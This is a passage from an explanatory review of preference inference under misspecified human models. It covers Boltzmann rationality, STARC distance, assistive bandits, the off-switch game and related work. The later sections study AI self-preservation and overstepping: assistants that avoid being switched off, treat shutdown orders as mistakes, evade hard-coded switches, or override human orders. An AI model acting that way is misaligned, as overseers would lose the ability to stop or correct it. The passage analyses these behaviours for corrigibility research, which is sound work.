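Their second result assumes *strong log-concavity*, which rules out such quirks. If the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive constant c. The curve can therefore have only one peak, so once raising the parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. For example, making chocolate even more rewarding will not cause someone who already prefers it to vanilla to switch to vanilla.

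Under this assumption,

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the first average runs over possible datasets and the second over the situations the person encounters.

Let d be the distance between the true parameters and those learned from unlimited data. The learned parameters maximize the average log-probability that the model assigns to the person's choices. This average curves downward at a rate of at least c, so moving from the learned parameters to the true ones lowers it by at least (c/2)d². The drop can't exceed the KL divergence, which is the gap in average log-probability between perfect predictions and the model's predictions at the true parameters. So (c/2)d² is at most the KL divergence, which bounds d. This argument uses only the shape of the learner's own model, which designers can inspect, although Hong and colleagues assume the same shape for the person's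 rule.

The bound is useful only if c is not too small. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the difference in reward lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and a KL divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.44. If the difference can lie between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7. The bound is looser because choosing an option 99% of the time looks much like choosing it 99.9% of the time, but the two imply quite different rewards. The bound shrinks with the square root of the divergence, so halving the bound requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

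Strong log-concavity can fail even when people choose sensibly. Suppose two shops lie uphill, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ, and a third shop, worth 6, lies downhill. Going uphill is best only if θ is below 4 or above 6. As θ grows, the probability of going uphill falls and then rises again, so a learner that sees the person go uphill can't tell which uphill shop they prefer. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind on a small grid.

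### Tests with simulated and real players

The researchers tested their bound in three 8-by-4 grid mazes. A simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a waypoint worth 1, and risked getting stuck in lava. Three moves in ten went in an unintended direction. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal.

In one set of tests, the person underestimated the chance of a stray move and was too willing to head for the goal. In another, they discounted the future more than the learner assumed and were too willing to stop at the waypoint. In both, small KL divergences led to small errors in the goal's inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one maze than in the others.

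In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the player wanted to land. Simulated players who misjudged their thrusters' power, or who were still learning the game, produced the same pattern. The researchers then recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad.

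The learner's model of these players acted like the imitation of the ten people with some probability, and like a near-optimal player otherwise. As the researchers raised that probability, the learner located the landing pad more accurately, and no small mismatch caused a sudden large error.

This is encouraging, but the mixture moves directly toward the truth. A new psychological theory might not, because it could correct one bias and leave another that the first had offset. The learner also had to estimate only a single number in every experiment, which left it few ways to make a mistake.

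### Which mismatches do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, placed no restrictions on the reward function and asked which mismatches still let the learner infer an acceptable one. They used two standards. Under the weaker standard, the inferred reward function must have the same optimal policies as the person's true one, so that maximizing it would be best for the person. Under the stronger standard, it must also rank the suboptimal policies correctly.

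A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. Suppose soup is worth 3 to a diner, salad 2 and pasta 0. The diner picks soup 50% of the time, pasta 30% and salad 20%, perhaps because the menu lists pasta before salad. The learner correctly infers that soup is best, but it also ranks pasta above salad, so it will be wrong about the best remaining dish if the kitchen runs out of soup.

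The Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to get the whole ranking right only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner's β can be wrong. The person's β may depend on their reward function as a whole, but it has to be the same for every choice they make. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who pays more attention to some comparisons than to others.

| What the learner assumes | When it still finds the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
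|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | Never, if there is any mismatch | Never, even without a mismatch |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | The person tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Only β is wrong |
| The person maximizes causal entropy | The person behaves as the model predicts for some reward function with the same optimal policies | Only the weight on entropy is wrong |

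The optimality model does so badly because optimal behaviour reveals only a person's favourite option. If two people share a favourite but disagree about everything else, the model predicts that they will behave identically.

The same principle explains the other entries. A mismatch is harmless if the person behaves exactly as the learner's model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences, because the learner then infers those equivalent preferences. The person choosing among sandwich shops did not meet this condition, because they behaved like a Boltzmann-rational person with different preferences.

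All three models lose even the weaker guarantee if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition function. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would at least give similar optimal policies, but in 2024 they found that this isn't guaranteed.

### A distance between preferences

To measure how wrong an inferred reward function is, we need a distance between reward functions. Comparing their values directly doesn't work. For a reward function R, 0.001R and −0.001R have almost the same values but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying R by 1,000 changes its values a lot but leaves the ranking the same.

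*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the *STARC distance* to measure how far apart two reward functions are. The calculation first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. These include *potential shaping*, which adds rewards and penalties that cancel out over time, and different ways of dividing a step's reward among its possible outcomes while keeping the same average. To remove them, the calculation replaces each reward function with the shortest one that differs from it only in these ways, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. It then rescales both replacements to a length of 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them.

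The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A learner that ignored the person's behaviour and reported that the person didn't care about anything would score 0.5, unless the report was true. In the example of the diner who picks pasta more often than salad, the distance is 0.55, although the learner is right about soup.

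The STARC distance limits how much a person can lose when an assistant switches to a policy that is better according to the inferred reward function. The worst possible loss, as a share of the gap between the person's best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance and at least another constant times it. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

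With this measure, the earlier principle extends to approximate answers. For a Boltzmann or causal entropy learner, the inferred preferences are always within ε of the person's own if and only if the person behaves as the learner's model predicts for preferences within ε of their own.

The definition of robustness in both papers excludes behaviour outside the range of the learner's model, so it doesn't cover the driver whose turns depend on a hidden errand. The bound from Hong and colleagues can apply to such behaviour, because maximum likelihood returns a closest fit even when nothing fits exactly.

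### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is guaranteed to be safe just because its predictions are always close to the person's behaviour. The Boltzmann and causal entropy models are both continuous, meaning that a small change in rewards causes only a small change in the predicted choices. Skalse and Abate show that for these models the STARC distance can come arbitrarily close to 1, however small the limit on the difference in behaviour.

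The simplest case is a person who is nearly indifferent between two options. With β = 1, someone who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who values it at 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking. The person loses almost nothing in absolute terms from this mistake, but the STARC distance measures loss relative to how much the person could gain or lose, so the reversal counts as a total error.

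The problem remains even if the learner excludes reward functions with small numbers, as long as it still considers every reward function of some particular size. A reward function can contain large numbers that affect no choice. If every drink is worth 100 and tea is worth an extra 0.01, the person is still nearly indifferent. The theorem would no longer apply if designers knew that the person's preferences had some minimum strength once such irrelevant numbers were removed. That is plausible for many decisions, which makes this result less worrying than the ones about discounting and dynamics.

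### An error of 0.01 in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is no longer guaranteed to be below 0.5. The learner may then do no better than if it had ignored the person. The theorem holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard models.

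We can see why in an environment with three places, based on an example in their appendix. A person at the start can go straight to the end for a reward of 1, or go through a halfway point for a reward of 0 on each of the two steps. The person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.90, and goes straight 73% of the time.

The learner has everything right except the discount factor, which it takes to be 0.91. It correctly infers that the detour as a whole is worth 1 less than the direct route. But if the two steps of the detour are worth u and v, its model requires only that

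u + 0.91v = 0.

The correct rewards, 0 and 0, satisfy this, but so do 182 and −200, which fit the person's behaviour equally well. At the person's own discount factor, the second pair would make the detour worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2, which is better than the direct route.

The same can happen with a smaller error. If the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.9001, rewards of 18,002 and −20,000 would also fit, and they would again make the detour worth 2. Ties like these are harmless if the assumed discount factor is right, because the rewards cancel exactly. Otherwise they leave a remainder equal to the error in the discount factor times the size of the later reward, and the data don't limit that size.

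The theorem compares the two reward functions at the same discount factor. An assistant that also planned with a discount factor of 0.91 would value the detour at 0 and choose the direct route, so its two mistakes would cancel out in this environment.

A similar problem arises if the learner is wrong about what actions do. Suppose someone on an icy floor tries to step right and is equally likely to land directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 3 for landing directly right and 0 for each diagonal averages 1 per attempt, as does a reward of −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. If the rewards for going left are the exact opposites, both reward functions predict the same behaviour on ice. On a dry floor, where people land where they aim, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. Skalse and Abate give this kind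 of example for a whole grid, and prove that being wrong about a single action in a single state is enough to rule out any guarantee that the error in the inferred reward is below 0.5.

### Why the two answers differ

Hong and colleagues seem to prove the reverse about discounting. They show that the KL divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ̃ is the discount factor the learner assumes and γ* is the one the person uses. With strong log-concavity, a small discount error therefore guarantees a small reward error. The constant is enormous, however. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500, which rules out almost nothing. The mazes did much better than that, so the experiments support the optimistic view more strongly than this formula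 does.

Both results can be true because they allow different sets of reward functions. In the mazes, the learner chose among 64 possible values for the goal, so it could not infer anything like a reward of 182 followed by −200. If any reward function is allowed, some changes to it leave every choice probability in the learner's model the same. The log-probability is then flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound from Hong and colleagues does not limit the error. Their assumption that only one set of parameters fits best also fails in that case. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

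Limiting the size of the rewards can keep the error in proportion to the mismatch. In the detour example, if designers know that no step is worth more than 5 either way, a discount error of 0.01 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.05. But the limit has to be true of the person. Real decisions can involve large rewards that nearly cancel, as when someone considering an operation weighs a terrible month against years of better health. A small error about discounting could well change the answer there.

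Skalse and Abate point out that some restrictions help for a trivial reason. For example, if only one step in the environment carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

The two groups also want different kinds of guarantee. For Skalse and Abate, one bad pair of reward functions breaks a guarantee, even if the learner would do well with nearly all others. Hong and colleagues average over datasets and the situations the person encounters, so a large mismatch in a rare situation has little effect on the average. Skalse and Abate describe a possible compromise. If the person's reward function probably belongs to some limited set, such as simple reward functions, and the learner picks its answer from that set, then any guarantee that holds on the set holds for the person with the same probability. They leave open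 which realistic sets would give a useful guarantee.

The same mistake can be small by one distance and large by the other. Suppose an option is worth 1.1 to someone, the learner estimates 0.9, and the only alternative is worth 1. The squared error is only 0.04, but the STARC distance is 1 because the learner ranks the two options backwards. By contrast, a learner that doubles every reward because it has the wrong β can have a large squared error and a STARC distance of 0.

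Designers therefore need to consider both the accuracy of the behavioural model and the range of reward functions the learner can choose from. A small mismatch that can be harmless when the learner estimates a few well-chosen parameters can cause an unbounded error when it can choose any reward function. Using fewer parameters makes the inference more stable, but also makes it more likely that the learner can't represent the person's real preferences.

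### What more data can and cannot fix

Two papers from late 2026 examine which errors shrink as a learner collects more observations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches a person. The part of its error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If the person's decisions don't fit the learner's model, another part of the error remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

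For a person who is more or less random than the learner assumes, that second part is at most a constant times the square of the relative mismatch. Increasing the mismatch from 10% to 20% can make this part up to four times as large, but it is small in both cases if the constant is moderate. This is consistent with the finding that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact. The paper still counts a loss because it includes the bonus for randomness in a policy's value, so the scale of the rewards matters. The result also requires the condition mentioned earlier, that one nearby reward function fits the person's behaviour in every environment, and many biases violate it.

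A third source of error is partial identifiability. Demonstrations in different environments can reduce it, but more demonstrations in the same environments cannot. In simulations with ten varied environments, a learner that saw 100 demonstrations in one of them had a worst-case loss of 0.18 in environments it had never seen. When it spread the 100 demonstrations over all ten in turn, that loss was 0.03. The simulated person followed the learner's model exactly, so the improvement came from removing ambiguity, not from correcting a mismatch.

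Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study an observer who watches somebody play slot machines. The player is still learning which machines pay best, and the observer sees the choices but not the winnings. The observer tries to infer how much worse the player currently thinks each machine is than the one they play most. This requires knowing how uncertain the player was at the start and how the player turns beliefs into choices.

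An error about the player's initial uncertainty mostly fades. If the player's initial belief about a machine has a variance of 1, the observer assumes 4, and the payouts have a variance of 1, then after one play the player's variance is 0.5 and the observer's estimate of it is 0.8. After 100 plays the two differ by less than 1%, because the player's experience outweighs the starting belief. In simulations with four machines, Petriconi and colleagues made the initial variance for one machine up to four times too large or too small. The errors were largest in the early rounds and generally declined over 2,000 rounds.

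An error about how the player chooses did not fade in the same way. When the observer used a slightly wrong formula to convert choice probabilities into beliefs, some error remained but stayed bounded. If the player also forms estimates differently from how the observer assumes, the difference adds a constant to the theoretical bound.

One of the paper's measures can give a misleading impression of progress. It adds up the errors from rounds in which the player picks a machine other than their usual one, and in which that machine and the usual one both had a reasonable chance of being picked. It then divides by the total number of rounds. As the player settles on a favourite, fewer rounds count and the average falls. When the average is taken over only the rounds that count, it levels off.

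The initial uncertainty fades as the player gains experience, but a wrong discount factor or choice formula affects the observer's calculation at every decision. Watching for longer therefore gives the observer more choices to misread in the same way.

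## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on the mistaken inference?

Unlike an observer who only watches, an assistant acts on what it infers about a person, and its actions change what the person does next. Its mistakes can therefore shape the evidence it needs to correct them.

### How an error feeds itself

Suppose an assistant watches a woman make her morning drink before it takes over the job. She prefers coffee, but she makes tea on the first three mornings because the coffee has run out. The assistant doesn't know this. It considers two hypotheses, that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee or 1 less. It assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so it expects her to pick her preferred drink 73% of the time. After three cups of tea, it puts the odds that she prefers tea at 20 to 1.

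The coffee is then restocked. If the assistant only kept watching, she would return to coffee, and three cups of it would bring the odds back to even. Instead, the assistant starts making her tea. She drinks it nine mornings out of ten because making another drink takes effort. The assistant's model leaves out that effort and predicts that a coffee lover would replace the tea 73% of the time, so the assistant counts each cup she drinks as evidence that she prefers tea. After ten mornings, with nine cups drunk and one replaced, the odds are about 60,000 to one in favor of her preferring tea.

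She replaced the cup to correct the assistant, but its model allows for lapses, so it treated the replacement as a lapse. She would now have to replace her tea eleven mornings in a row to bring the odds back to even. A learner with a wrong model can become just as confident from passive data, but here the assistant also removed the choices that would have shown its mistake.

If she drinks a cup of tea, that is evidence that she wanted tea only if she would have refused it had she wanted coffee. The assistant has to interpret this action, like any other, in light of her whole policy, and that policy changed when the assistant started making the drinks.

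### People who are still finding out what they like

A person reorganizing a desk may try several arrangements to see what works. A robot that takes each arrangement as a considered choice will help bring back ones the person was only testing. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this problem with slot machines. In each round, the person suggests a machine and the assistant decides which one to play. The person sees what it pays, but the assistant sees only the suggestions.

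An assistant can safely play the machine a person suggests most often if the person knows which machine is best and only slips occasionally. This can fail if the person is still learning and always suggests the machine with the best average so far. Suppose they know that a familiar machine pays 60% of the time. A new one pays 80% of the time but loses on its first play, so they go back to suggesting the familiar one. The assistant takes their suggestions as evidence that the familiar machine is better and keeps playing it. The person never sees the new machine pay, so they never suggest it again. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant like these can get stuck permanently on the worse machine.

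An assistant that knew the person was learning could play the new machine a few more times and then see which one the person suggested. If the person suggests the machine with the best average more often than any other, an assistant that keeps trying every machine, but less and less often, will eventually play the best one almost all the time.

The researchers simulated people who played four machines for 50 rounds, each using one of five learning strategies. They trained an assistant for each strategy, and another for a person who already knows the best machine but errs at random. The table shows how much each assistant changed total winnings compared with having no assistant.

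| How the person learns | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes the person already knows | Assistant that assumes "best so far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes a random machine | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
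| Favours machines that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

An assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant for four of the five strategies. The same was true in almost every case when the researchers had the person and the assistant take turns or let the assistant choose when to step in.

Some wrong models did little harm. An assistant that assumed the person usually picks the best machine so far helped all four imperfect learners, even though the assumption was wrong for three of them. But a person who really did choose this way gained from the assistant with the right model and was made worse off by each of the other five. An assistant that assumed an almost optimal learner lowered the winnings of every kind of person but one. Chan and colleagues leave open what makes one wrong model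 safer than another.

The second row shows how much an assistant's performance can depend on its model of the person. Someone who switches machines after every loss never settles on a good one when playing alone, but each of their suggestions reveals whether the last play paid. An assistant that knows this can, in principle, do as well as if it saw the payouts. With the wrong model, the same suggestions led to twice the regret. These results come from simulations of simple strategies, so they show that an assistant's help can be harmful when it ignores the person's learning, but not how often this would happen with real people.

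### People who act in order to teach

People may also behave differently because they know an assistant is watching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a *literal* person, who just pursues the goal, with a *pedagogic* one, who acts to teach the assistant the goal. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

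A robot that starts at even odds on whether the grass is forbidden sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises the probability that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain, because a teacher who was happy with the grass would have used it. That certainty is unjustified if the person is actually literal. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

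Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game in which the two share a payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second assumes that people who try to teach a literal robot do at least as well as those who don't. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a literal person as a teacher.

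They then used data from sixty people who moved through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or took away points. In half of the setups, people were asked only to earn points, and in the others they were told that a learner would watch. As the theorem implies, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

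One reason may be that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, that mix of teachers cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. But at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

A model that predicts people better does not necessarily solve the problem. In an example equivalent to one of theirs, six guests want coffee and three want tea. A third of each group answers "whatever's easiest", and the rest name their drink. One robot knows how often each group gives the evasive answer but wrongly assumes that the two drinks are equally popular, so after an evasive answer it still considers coffee and tea equally likely. A second robot makes the same assumption and also wrongly believes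 that two thirds of coffee drinkers are evasive, though it is right about tea drinkers. It predicts the answers less well, but its two errors cancel after an evasive answer, so it gives coffee the correct probability of two thirds.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic assumption with a case where a literal robot assistant leaves the person no way to correct it. They are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block, and the robot places the last.

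Suppose the robot assigns a 25% probability to the person wanting the low shape. Someone who wants it must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so a literal robot expects them to start at the side half the time. When the person places a block at the side, the probability of the low shape rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × ½) = 40%, so the robot still puts its own block on top. If the person instead starts on top, the probability of the low shape falls to zero and the robot finishes the tall one. A person who wants the low shape therefore can't get it, even if the robot assumes that they are perfectly rational.

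Reasoning about teaching breaks the tie. A person who wants the tall shape does better to start with a block on top, because even a literal robot can then identify the goal with certainty. A block at the side then means the low shape, and a robot that uses this convention responds correctly whatever its initial belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The proof assumes that the person is close to perfectly rational and anticipates how a literal robot would interpret each move.

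They argue that the pedagogic robot is more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is true, but responsiveness is not the same as success. If a quarter of people want the low shape, the four pairings finish the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person is literal |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 62.5% |
| Robot expects a literal person | 75% | 75% |

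The lower figure on the right arises because half of the literal people who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot interprets that as a request for the low one. The ranking matches the theorem from Milli and Dragan. The pedagogic robot lets everyone who knows the convention get what they want, but people who don't know it get worse results.

### Why uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to defer

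If an assistant might be wrong, we at least want it to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that an assistant has a reason to allow this if it wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. In their model, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

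Suppose a household robot might throw out a pile of papers. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner stops the robot whenever the papers matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse with a perfectly rational person, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

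The argument for waiting weakens if people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. Above 40%, waiting is worse than acting. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should wait only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Acting without waiting is sometimes the right behaviour. In an example from the paper, a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

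A misspecified model causes trouble because the assistant uses that same model to estimate its own chance of error, so it grows confident even when the model is wrong. The assistant that made tea assumed that its owner picked the wrong drink 27% of the time. After she chose tea twice, it estimated its own chance of being wrong at 12%, so it already had no reason to ask her.

An assistant can also be uncertain about the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but no answer would stop it from making paperclips. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends this objection by distinguishing doubt about which utility function a person has from doubt about whether they have one at all.

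Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the person's preferences only by waiting. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. They find that an AI may then avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational.

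### Obedience and missing features

An assistant that obeyed every order would avoid these problems, but it would also carry out bad orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They prove that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model can do better for them by inferring their preferences than by following every order. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person.

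With a wrong model, that gain can become a loss. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out features that people care about or included irrelevant ones. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the right features and still ended up doing as well as possible. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been and sometimes did worse than one that simply followed orders.

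Suppose a self-driving car can drive at 30, 50 or 70, and scores each option only by multiplying the speed by a fixed weight. A positive weight makes 70 best, and a negative weight makes 30 best. A passenger might order 50 because it balances comfort against time, but no nonzero weight makes 50 best, so the car will override that order every time.

A wrong β matters less, since it doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood. It can change the actions of a robot that also uses a prior, because β determines how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to the prior.

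Milli and colleagues recommend models with more features, so that the robot errs towards obedience. They also suggest having it obey for a trial period and keep obeying if its model fails to explain the person's first orders. This helped in their simulations when features were missing.

### A shutdown order that the assistant cannot understand

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a trial in which a robot must predict a person's actions can miss the error it is meant to catch. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as the same one, and the person always chooses the better of the two. The robot predicts this "single" action perfectly and passes the trial, but when it then acts on its own, it performs the worse action every time.

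Carey's main example is a programming error. An assistant can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, and the assistant's reward function gives the bad outcome a value of +54. A faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. Half of the faulty cases end in a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average.

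Adding an off switch doesn't help. Being switched off is worth 0, and the faulty assistant believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A sensible person wouldn't want to stop it in either case, so it treats the order to shut down as a mistake and carries on.

The earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the truth is among the assistant's hypotheses. Suppose the faulty assistant gave a 10% probability to its reward function having the wrong sign, and expected mistaken shutdown orders at most 1% of the time. An order to shut down would then raise the probability that the action was harmful from 5% to more than 80%, and the assistant would stop. Carey objects to this kind of remedy because the assistant would need doubts about everything that could matter, and he argues that reasoning about all of those possibilities is intractable.

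Programmers could instead hard-code the assistant to shut down on command. In Carey's game, the person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the assistant disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty assistant will avoid situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound assistant switch itself off. A reward that exactly offsets what the assistant loses by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and an assistant that has no incentive to remove or evade it.

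*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that, to its author's knowledge, the framework's inventors never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. That is fair to them, but it doesn't make programming errors less likely. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what a person wants, and building one is an open problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. Such proposals don't make the assistant's inferences more accurate, but its willingness to accept correction would depend less on them.

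### An assistant for real people

Most of this work used small games and simulated people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main example has only two goals, whereas the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. In that game, the player and the assistant gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed to produce a useful assistant. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions. In tests with a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7%.

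To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of the player. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models with the recordings. The table shows each model's prediction error (cross entropy), where lower is better.

| Model of the player | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to earn reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
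| Trained to earn reward, with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained only to earn reward, one of which approximated Boltzmann rationality, built far too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The pure imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The models that combined imitation with planning matched human behavior most closely overall. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with player models it hadn't been trained with, and the assistants trained with combined models generally did best.

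Real people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones too, so it could interpret at least this kind of correction.

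This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful even when its model of people is imperfect. But the researchers gave each player a fixed design and let them practise building it first. The players didn't have to work out what they wanted, and a misplaced block was easy to see and undo. The study therefore didn't test the conditions in which ignoring learning caused harm in the slot-machine simulations.

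### Guarantees for repeated assistance

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate over many rounds. Each round is a short assistance game in which the person, who knows their current preference, acts first. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% (a fraction of 1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would earn over all the rounds, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

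The assistant in this result sees the reward after every round, so it can learn directly which responses work. It doesn't need a behavioural model that could be misspecified. An assistant inferring preferences usually doesn't see the reward, as in the example of the woman who drank her tea to save herself the bother.

The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular algorithm, which works out a good joint strategy and then plays the human half of it. For faster learning, the two must also agree on a code in advance, so that the person can use a sequence of actions to tell the assistant which strategy to use. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but they can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, as they would if someone developed a taste for tea after months of finding it on the table. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits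 on learning to assist when preferences depend on the past in this way.

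## Can the decision rule be learned together with the preferences?

The wrong behavioural model can do a lot of damage, so a learner might do better to infer the decision rule along with the preferences. Knowing the rule would help, since Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knows a person's bias can learn more from them than from someone perfectly rational. But a learner that has to infer both has two unknowns and only the person's behaviour as evidence.

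### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Suppose someone can have cake or fruit after dinner and always takes the cake. With two possible preferences and two desserts, there are four possible decision rules: the person follows their preference, goes against it, takes cake regardless or takes fruit regardless. Two of these rules lead a cake lover to take cake (following their preference and taking cake regardless), and two lead a fruit lover to take it (going against their preference and taking cake regardless). If all four rules are equally likely to begin with, choosing cake is no evidence for either preference.

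Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule turns that reward function into that behaviour. A rule that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. The result holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer cannot help.

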